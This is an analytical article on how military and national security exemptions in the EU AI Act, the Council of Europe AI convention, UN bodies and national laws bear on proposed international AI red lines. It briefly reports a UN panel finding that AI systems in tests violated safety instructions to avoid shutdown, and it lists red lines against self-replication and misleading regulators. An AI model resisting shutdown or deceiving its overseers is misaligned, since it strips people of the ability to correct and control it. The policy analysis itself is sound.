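# Military and national security exemptions in AI rules and international red lines

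## Red lines, exemptions and military developers

A red line is an agreed limit that no developer or user of artificial intelligence (AI) covered by the agreement may cross, whatever the benefit. Scientists and campaigners have asked states to adopt such limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Armed forces and intelligence services also build and buy AI, but the main rules so far largely leave them out. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both have exclusions for defence or national security. Whoever drafts an international red line has to decide whether to copy those exclusions. A military exemption takes armed forces, defence activities or military AI systems out of a rule, while a national security exemption also takes out intelligence services and other state security work.

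Governments do not yet have a text that could include such a clause. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two weeks earlier, governments, researchers and AI companies had pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). In September, 22 leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (how parties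 to an agreement check that the others comply) and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Nobody signed for the United States or China. The only line in the statement that bears on armed forces is a general one about international law.

### Use limits and system limits

A use limit is a red line on what people do with AI. Examples include bans on letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and on using autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. A system limit is a red line on what an AI system may be or do, whoever built it. For example, one system limit prohibits systems from copying themselves without human permission, and another prohibits building a system that its operators cannot shut down immediately.

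Much of the literature distinguishes "unacceptable uses" of AI from "unacceptable behaviours" by AI systems. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to illustrate the difference. A use limit prohibits anyone from deploying a system to monitor public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. Under a system limit, the developer must build the system so that it will not track its owner's neighbours, even when the owner tells it to or tries to trick it into doing so.

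Enforcement also differs between use limits and system limits. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, expects governments to enforce use limits as they enforce most rules on human conduct, with penalties after a violation. For system limits, it would add requirements that developers must meet before deployment, such as licensing, certification and a safety case (a written argument that the system is safe for its intended setting).

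A military exemption would also affect a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions differently from a ban on self-copying systems. Only a state with nuclear weapons can hand a launch decision to AI, so the first ban would bind practically nobody if it exempted armed forces. The second would still bind every commercial laboratory. How much protection the exemption would remove from the second ban is harder to judge, because a system that copies itself out of a military network is presumably as hard to recall as one that copies itself out of a company's.

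### What scientists and campaigners have proposed

The Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised it. The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 people and 70 organisations as supporters. Ten of the signatories were Nobel laureates and nine were former heads of state or ministers. Signatories from the AI industry included OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the body that verifies the ban on chemical weapons, also signed. The call now has the support of more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

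The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Guterres's request in November in effect gave states another year. The call lists dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and "national and international security concerns", but it names no red lines and does not mention armed forces. The closest it comes is a demand that "all advanced AI providers" be accountable to shared thresholds, but a state laboratory that builds a model for its own army may not count as a provider.

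For examples one has to go to the questions and answers on the campaign's site. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines say there that they endorse none in particular and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples of prohibited uses are:

- giving AI authority over nuclear launch
- killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
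- passing AI off as a human being
- exploiting or manipulating children
- persuading whole populations with more than human skill

Their examples of prohibited behaviours are:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure
- help with developing weapons of mass destruction
- self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation
- systems that nobody can terminate once humans have lost control of them

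The sorting is a little rough, because the organisers file releasing a cyber agent under behaviours, although it is something people do. Half the list concerns armed forces or intelligence services: nuclear launch and autonomous weapons are outright military matters, and cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance are largely military or intelligence work.

An older statement is more definite. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that brings together Chinese and Western scientists, convened in Beijing. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, took part. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, all of them system limits. No AI system should:

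- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

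The Beijing red lines contain no military exemption. Read literally, the weapons line would bar AI systems that cross it from a nuclear power's own warhead laboratory, and the cyber line would bar them from a military cyber command. It is not clear that the scientists meant to go that far. They mostly proposed the enforcement tools of civilian regulation. Governments would register large models and training runs, and countries would need adequate domestic rules to get access to global markets. Losing that access would not affect a laboratory that sells nothing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, would have developers demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines. A state laboratory would therefore be demonstrating this to another part of its own government.

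Senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day in Beijing and expressed enthusiasm, according to the organisers' own account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Their enthusiasm for the scientists' statement did not commit any government to it. The group has since turned to a danger that governments find easier to discuss, the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological capabilities. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes an appeal to states to act together against this spread, with a warning that non-state actors will soon have some abilities that only states had before. A state can support this appeal without changing its own programmes.

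A red line's wording can also exempt the military without saying so. The IDAIS red line on weapons covers "actors" of any kind, but the World Economic Forum article by Russell and his co-authors has AI systems refuse to help "malicious actors", and the essay on the OECD site has them refuse an "unauthorised user". A defence ministry would not consider itself either one, so it could read both rules as not applying to it. On physical attacks, the World Economic Forum article explicitly says that AI systems must not harm people autonomously, except possibly in regulated military applications that comply with the laws of war. Russell and his co-authors also want a good red line to hold across all contexts, and they concede that some of their examples don't meet their own criteria.

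### Three ways to write an exemption

An exemption by use depends on what the AI is used for. *Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act, which sets the law's scope, excludes systems "where and in so far" as people market or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", and under *Recital 24* this includes both public and private bodies. The same model can therefore be covered by the Act in a hospital and exempt in a command post, and an army that uses AI for a civilian purpose is not exempt simply because it is an army.

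An exemption by system depends on what a product was built for. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of digital products, exempts products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and products specifically designed to process classified information. Because of the words "or modified", an ordinary commercial product that a contractor has reworked for an army can be exempt. The European Commission's draft, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), would have kept that product under the law, because its defence clause covered only products developed exclusively for such purposes.

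An exemption by actor depends on who builds or uses a system. It lists armed forces, and perhaps intelligence services and contractors, and frees them from the rule in everything they do. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, exempts warships from its environmental provisions regardless of what they are doing. For AI, this would be the simplest of the three designs to apply to a state laboratory, but it would be awkward to apply to a company with both military and civilian customers.

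All of these are part of the rule itself and apply to every party. A reservation is one state's declaration, on joining a treaty, that a provision will not bind it or will bind it only in modified form. The other parties' obligations to one another do not change. A derogation suspends obligations temporarily. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, a state may suspend some of its duties during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but must resume them afterwards. A military exemption, by contrast, requires no emergency and has no end date.

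A self-judging clause is an exemption that lets the state invoking it decide whether its conditions are met. The standard example is the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. But in 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that it could review whether certain conditions, such as a war or other emergency in international relations, were present. Drafters can make any of the three designs self-judging or leave the decision to a court or an inspectorate. An exemption for "military use" is much narrower if an outside body can review it than if the state decides for itself what qualifies.

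### What counts as military, and who builds it

The terms "military", "defence" and "national security" are each broader than the last. Military purposes are those of armed forces. Defence covers more, though how much more is debatable. When the AI Act was still a draft, ECNL (2022), a European civil society group, asked whether an exclusion for military activities undertaken for defence would cover peacekeeping, conflict prevention, post-conflict stabilisation and helping other countries fight terrorism on their territory. National security also includes the work of intelligence services, but its limits are unclear. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, says it is hard to distinguish from public security, which is ordinary police work. A one-word change can therefore matter, such as the Cyber Resilience Act's change from "military" in the draft to "defence"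 in the final text.

In this section, a military developer is anyone who builds or adapts AI for armed forces or intelligence services. There are three main kinds.

A state laboratory works for its own government and may never put anything on a market, while a contractor builds a dedicated system to a military order. A dedicated military system would not have gone through the AI Act's conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law's requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* records a dispute about whether that is a problem. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that checking a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected data and trained the model. Gambula, taking the defence side, replied that military systems already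 have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. Both may be right, but those standards can be strict without containing any of the limits on the IDAIS list.

Other companies adapt commercial models. Their products are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military purposes, and the companies may have rules of their own. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Anthropic had set these use limits itself, and they applied only to its own models.

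The design of the exemption decides which of these developers a red line would still reach:

| Developer | Exemption by use | Exemption by system | Exemption by actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Exempt while the work is purely military | Exempt for systems it builds only for the military | Exempt in everything it does |
| Contractor with a dedicated system | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the clause lists contractors |
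| Company adapting a commercial model | Exempt for military use, bound for civilian use | Bound for the commercial model; exempt for the military version if the clause includes modified systems | Bound, unless a supplier counts as a contractor, in which case its civilian work may escape too |

### Would an exemption work, and at what price?

The usual reason for offering a military exemption is that states would refuse the rule without it, but an exemption may not be enough to persuade some states. According to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country wanted no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. That objection goes well beyond weapons, so exempting armed forces would not address it. Other governments may have narrower concerns that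 such an exemption would resolve.

States might also exempt themselves even if the rules contain no exemption. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists national security exemptions among the hurdles they saw for limits on loss of control. Participants thought governments and frontier AI companies would probably cite national security, claim that superficial human oversight was good enough, and argue that winning the race against adversaries served everyone. The discussion was off the record, so readers cannot tell how many of the 76 thought so. If they were right, a written exemption might allow little that states would not have done anyway, but it would make the evasion lawful.

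Would a military exemption lead states to agree to a red line they would otherwise reject? If so, how much of the danger would the red line still cover?

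## What existing AI rules exclude

Governments have exempted their armed forces from the main AI rules so far, but they have not yet had to decide whether to do the same in an international red line on frontier AI. The existing exemptions differ, and some of the differences in wording would matter a great deal in a red line.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's exclusion has three parts, all in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full. The first protects member states' powers over national security, whichever body a government assigns the task to. The second excludes systems with "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes. The third excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. A European army could therefore buy target analysis from a system running on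 an American contractor's servers, and the Act would not apply to the contractor.

The word "exclusively" matters more to suppliers than to armies. A company that sells its product to hospitals as well as armies is not marketing it exclusively for military purposes, so it must comply with the Act. The army's own use stays exempt, and under recital 24 the supplier's duties do not restrict that use. The army still gets some benefit from those duties, because the supplier must meet the Act's requirements before selling the product to anyone.

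The exclusion mentions only "AI systems". The Act has separate duties for companies that place general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, on the EU market. Elsewhere in Article 2, the legislators wrote "AI systems or AI models" when they meant both. So a company with a frontier model on the EU market probably keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. A state laboratory that builds a model only for its own ministry would not be covered by the model rules anyway, because they apply only to models placed on the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, whether the developer is civilian or military, except for tests in real-world conditions.

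Recital 24 justifies the exclusions for defence and national security separately. Both exclusions rest partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For defence, the legislators added that public international law already governs the field and is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, they cited its operational needs and the national rules that apply to it.

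The EU's reasoning has different consequences for armies and intelligence services. If international law is the better framework for military AI, a treaty setting red lines for armed forces would be consistent with that reasoning, and a European government could not easily cite the AI Act to oppose one. A defence ministry would presumably reply that the legislators meant existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, rather than new limits. The national security argument does not support a treaty in the same way, because it leaves intelligence services to national law. A European government could therefore consistently accept an international red line for its army and refuse the same one for its intelligence service.

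The exclusion also lifts the Act's outright bans, because the whole regulation "does not apply" within it. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited a short list of practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils, with some exceptions. These bans are about the closest thing to a set of limits on AI use in force anywhere. An intelligence service that scrapes social media to build a database of faces may break national law or the European Convention on Human Rights, but it does not break the AI Act. The legislators could have lifted only the documentation and testing duties and kept Article 5 in force for everyone, but they also lifted the bans on practices that the EU considers unacceptable in principle.

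### How the EU exclusion grew

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a recital limited that exclusion to uses under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The draft had no exclusion for national security, so an intelligence service would have had to argue from the EU treaties that the Act did not apply to it.

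The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the European Union, widened the clause. Slovenia, which held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2021, added national security in a compromise text that November. In December 2022 the Council agreed a position that dropped the word "exclusively" and left out activities "concerning military, defence or national security", whoever carried them out. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's military clause. In the final talks, France led the governments that insisted on a broad exclusion, including for work that armed forces contract out.

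In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on the Council's longer list but restored the word "exclusively". They did not make the same change to recital 24, whose opening sentence still follows the Council's wording and omits "exclusively". A recital cannot override an article, so the narrower wording should prevail in court, but a supplier could still cite the recital to argue that its system is exempt.

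It is hard to tell from this history whether governments would have blocked the Act without the wider exclusion. The Act passed with nearly everything they asked for on defence and security, and they never had to vote on a version without that exclusion.

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions. They use the EU Court of Justice's fairly narrow description of national security, but they do not bind the courts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify the Act and postpone many of its duties but leave Article 2(3) unchanged.

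### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention contains general duties on matters such as human dignity, transparency and accountability, not red lines for frontier models. It covers national security and defence in separate clauses that work quite differently.

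Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, but it may do so. The clause comes with an understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The exemption covers private companies as well as state bodies. Ordinary policing stays under the convention unless national security is at stake, and so does a dual-use system insofar as its intended purposes are unrelated to national security.

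These conditions probably add less than they seem to. They hold a party to obligations it already has under other treaties, not to the convention's own principles on transparency and oversight. The drafters also did not settle what happens if a party breaks the conditions. The party arguably then loses the exemption for that activity, but "with the understanding that" is weak wording for such a consequence.

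Article 3(2) lacks a phrase such as "which it considers necessary" that would make it expressly self-judging. But the convention does not create a court, and the parties follow up on its implementation among themselves, so in practice a state will mostly decide for itself what its national security interests are.

Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It gives parties no choice and sets no conditions. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit. They noted in the explanatory report that international law still covers AI in national defence.

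The defence clause therefore exists largely because in 1949 the organisation's members barred it from defence matters. This makes Article 3(4) weak evidence that governments think armed forces should be free of AI limits in general. The UN General Assembly could not give the same reason for excluding military AI, because it passes resolutions on weapons every year.

Having separate clauses for national security and national defence gives states an incentive to describe their work as defence. For example, some signals intelligence services are part of a defence ministry. A government can avoid the conditions in Article 3(2), and face no others, by classing these services' work as national defence rather than national security.

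The convention is also fairly loose outside these exemptions. Public authorities and companies acting on their behalf must apply it, but for other companies each party may choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) cites media reports that named the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel among the states that wanted to leave out the private sector entirely. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A limit on AI systems copying themselves would have to apply during development, so a drafter who reused all of Article 3 would weaken the limit for civilian laboratories too.

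### Objections to the convention and its status

Civil society groups opposed the national security exemption during the negotiations. ECNL (2023) pointed out that human rights law already lets states restrict rights for national security, as long as the restriction is clear in law, necessary and proportionate. A blanket exemption removes this case-by-case test. One counterargument was that the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, as the general law. ECNL replied that states from outside the Council of Europe would probably ratify the AI convention too. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States have since signed it, and none of them is a party to the European Convention.

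The reference to human rights law in Article 3(2) partly meets this objection, but the obligations that apply are those each state has already accepted, and these vary considerably between signatories. SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at ECNL, as calling the wording of the convention's principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it raised serious questions about whether anyone could enforce them. SecurityWeek cited the national security clause as a prime example, commenting that in tense times a state can define almost anything as relevant to national security.

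Babická and Giacomin, who worked at the International Commission of Jurists, argue that the drafters drew the wrong conclusion about defence from the Statute. The Council of Europe has no competence over military operations or weaponry, but it does have competence over human rights, which continue to apply in war. The European Convention on Human Rights has an article on suspending some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if the convention did not apply then. This argument seems right, and it means the drafters could have covered the human rights effects of military AI without regulating weapons, although they would have had to separate the two in every case.

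Babická and Giacomin also report that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed solely for national security and defence, to bring the convention into line with the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had excluded only military systems, but the member states widened the exclusion, and the Commission then sought the wider version in the convention. Something similar could happen with a red line, since a government that has exempted its security services in domestic law has a reason to want the same exemption in the treaty.

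Article 3(2) of the convention lets each party choose whether to exclude national security activities. A 2025 proposal on the EU's position under the convention, available on EU Monitor, treats this optional exemption as a complete one, describing those activities as outside the convention's scope. It also notes the matching exclusion in the AI Act, which it calls the main EU law for implementing the convention.

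Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, according to a legal commentary titled *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In late October, the entry of the same title in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl) listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

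Ratification of the treaty has been slow, even though it leaves out defence and national security and imposes only mild duties. The exclusion may have helped to get signatures. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, which all have large military AI programmes, signed on the first day. China and Russia took no part in the negotiations and have not signed.

When it ratified the convention, the EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act. As a result, the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) of the Act now also affects which European companies the convention will cover. Norway has promised to apply the principles to private companies directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

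### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's main bodies on AI governance also exclude military AI, although neither makes rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. The preamble of the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states that the resolution and the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain".

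Diplomats added this limit in stages. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of early consultations from February, had no military limit. The second revision of the draft resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the two bodies, so a reader could have taken them as background.

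The third revision of the United Nations text added a statement that the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), which dates this version to 24 June, listed the clarification among the main additions. The fourth revision, from 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the General Assembly adopted that wording. In about five months, the text had gone from having no such limit to restricting what a scientific panel may work on. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so no voting record shows which states wanted the limit.

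The limit is narrower than the AI Act's in one respect, because it covers AI "for military purposes" and does not mention national security or intelligence services. The founding resolution also makes human rights a topic for the Dialogue. On a plain reading, the Panel could study mass surveillance by an intelligence service, as long as the surveillance was not military. States that run such programmes might not accept this reading.

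The Panel can still produce much of the evidence for system limits. The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. These findings are about the technology, so they should hold for a similar model in a military network. On malicious use, however, the summary mentions criminals and "novice private actors". Because the Panel must stay out of military affairs, it can hardly assess what happens when a general staff relies on AI for a nuclear launch decision, and the evidence for that use limit would have to come from elsewhere.

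Military AI has still come up at the Dialogue despite this limit. Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that Guterres warned at the opening of the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield. His speech did not put the subject on the agenda, however. The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, and under the resolution those consultations are part of a non-military process. If the framework that Guterres asked for in November came out of the same process, it would start with a military exemption that nobody had negotiated for it. The General Assembly could avoid this by giving the framework its own mandate. It can also reconsider the terms of both bodies during its review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

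The UN discusses military AI on a separate track from civilian AI. The General Assembly affirmed in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It later agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes many of the conversations about AI, peace and security as still exploratory. A frontier model that serves both a ministry of health and a ministry of defence would fall partly under the civilian track and partly under the military one, and neither has a mandate to consider the model as a whole.

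### National laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, does not apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security. It leaves the details to a presidential decree, so the government decides how far the exemption extends. The act imposes safety duties on systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which are roughly the models a frontier red line would cover. A Korean defence laboratory that trained such a system for its own use would have none of these duties.

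The Korean exclusion appears narrower than the EU's when an army adopts a commercial product. The AI Act's exclusion covers any exclusively military use, whatever the system was developed for. South Korea's law excludes only AI that is both developed and used solely for defence or security, and a commercial company's general-purpose model was not developed solely for those purposes. Read literally, the law still covers the model when the army runs it. In practice this matters mainly to the company, because the law places most of its duties on businesses.

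Italy's AI law, adopted in September 2025 to accompany the AI Act, defines its national security and defence exclusion by institution as well as by purpose. It excludes the intelligence services' national security work, the armed forces' defence work, the national cybersecurity agency's work to protect national security, and police work against certain crimes that threaten national security. These activities must still respect the fundamental rights in the Italian constitution. Naming the institutions makes the exclusion easier to apply than one based on purpose alone, and makes it easier to see how many bodies have an exemption.

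### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The United States has no comparable federal law on frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the companies accepted independent audits of their frontier systems, but that the accord is not legally binding.

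An accord of this kind hardly needs a military exemption, because its safety commitments are promises by companies about their own systems and don't bind government laboratories. It is less clear whether the commitments cover the companies' own military work. Controls inside a company could apply to every model it trains, including one it later adapts for the Department of War. But a company that polices itself has a large say in whether its auditors see a classified contract, and the government, as the customer, would have a say too.

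Red lines that companies adopt without their governments can look universal because they contain no exemption, but they can still leave out every developer that is not a company.

### The exclusions side by side

In the table, an exemption "by subject" leaves out a whole field of activity, whoever works in it and whatever they use.

| Instrument | Wording | Design of the exemption | What remains bound |
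|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | By use, whoever the user is | Suppliers that also market the product for civilian purposes; civilian uses; probably general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | A party "shall not be required to apply" it to national security activities | By use, at each party's choice | Ordinary policing; civilian uses of dual-use systems; states' existing duties under international law |
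| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | "Matters relating to national defence" are outside its scope | By subject, without conditions | Nothing under the convention; other international law still applies |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | "limited to the non-military domain" | By subject | Neither body binds anyone; both may examine civilian AI and, on a plain reading, non-military intelligence work |
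| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security | By system and use together, with details set by decree | Businesses whose AI also has other purposes |
| Italy's AI law | Work of listed bodies for defence or national security | By actor and use together | The same bodies' other work; constitutional rights in all of it |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments by six companies | By actor in effect, because state laboratories made no commitments | The six companies, by their own promise |

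## The case for exempting militaries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) make the fullest published case for leaving armed forces out of an international agreement, though they would like to include militaries eventually. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation of frontier AI meets minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries AI chips. The scheme covers only civilian AI, which they define as all AI except what a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence.

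Governments and defence analysts have added arguments about law and secrecy. The combined case has five premises:

1. States will not sign rules that reach their armed forces.
2. Companies build most frontier AI, so civilian rules still cover most development.
3. Armed forces already have their own law.
4. Secrecy makes ordinary audits of military systems unworkable.
5. States can widen a partial agreement later.

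Two of these five points are enough to make the case. If states refuse rules for their armies, a red line could enter into force only with a military exemption. It would still cover most frontier AI development if companies build most of those systems.

### Whether states would sign

The best recent evidence that they would not comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without starting treaty negotiations because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its legal status.

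*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) gives a reason to expect the same for AI in general. Mahmood argues that rivals have signed strategic arms treaties only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. He estimates that America leads in AI by six to twelve months. Some policymakers in Washington now want to extend that lead to as much as two years before they negotiate with China.

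But governments do accept some military limits. The day before the CCW conference ended, Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported the US Treasury Secretary's account of an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. A supporter of exemption would reply that an understanding between two leaders is much easier to accept than a treaty, because neither army has to let anyone check its compliance. That seems right, but it narrows the premise to the claim that states refuse binding rules on weapons they want. They may still accept a limit on use that they would have chosen for themselves.

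### Harmless or hollow?

Companies build most frontier AI. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. The government's dependence on these companies has since become official policy. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Department of War announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a joint commentary with Horowitz, former National Security Agency (NSA) official Vinh Nguyen writes that American security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own.

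If armies use the models that companies build, the effect of a military exemption depends on the red line. The exemption could be harmless, because civilian rules would already have shaped those models, or it could undermine the rules, because the companies' most dangerous customers wouldn't have to follow them.

A military exemption from a system limit that applies during training is fairly harmless at first, because a company that has to show that its model will not copy itself without permission delivers the same model to the army. The exemption causes more trouble after delivery. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump allowed agencies to customise commercial models or develop their own, and told them to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge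 and approval. A supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw in a fielded model therefore can't switch it off or patch it without that approval, and neither can a civilian regulator that works through the supplier.

Exempting militaries from use limits changes little in practice. When Anthropic refused to drop the use limits in its contract, the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The courts have disagreed. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported in August that a judge in Northern California had found the designation to be unlawful retaliation. In September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). Either way, a company can refuse to sell,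 but the army can still buy a similar model elsewhere.

Trager and colleagues partly address this problem by defining the exemption to cover only what the state itself builds. A company's model would stay under the rules even if the customer were an army. However, they also write that the line between civilian and military AI depends on "the application context of the technology", which would exempt the same model once the army uses it. The two definitions conflict in what is now the usual case, a commercial model adapted for military use. To make the exemption harmless, a drafter would have to keep the supplier's duties in force after the sale and specify who is responsible for a model that the army has retrained. Even then, strict civilian rules would give armed forces a reason to train more models themselves.

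### How civilian rules reach exempt armies

In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Cheverton (2025) compared AI rules in five jurisdictions and several international bodies, and asked how they could affect defence despite its exemptions. She worked for the British Ministry of Defence for fifteen years, and Primer AI, a company that sells to defence customers, sponsored the study.

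Civilian AI rules affect militaries most clearly through their suppliers. Rules on general-purpose models can change which products armies can buy, even if the armies' own use is exempt. Limits on police use of AI can shrink the market for surveillance tools and so raise the price of similar tools for counterterrorism. A public register of AI systems could omit every military model but still list the commercial models they are built on, which might help an adversary.

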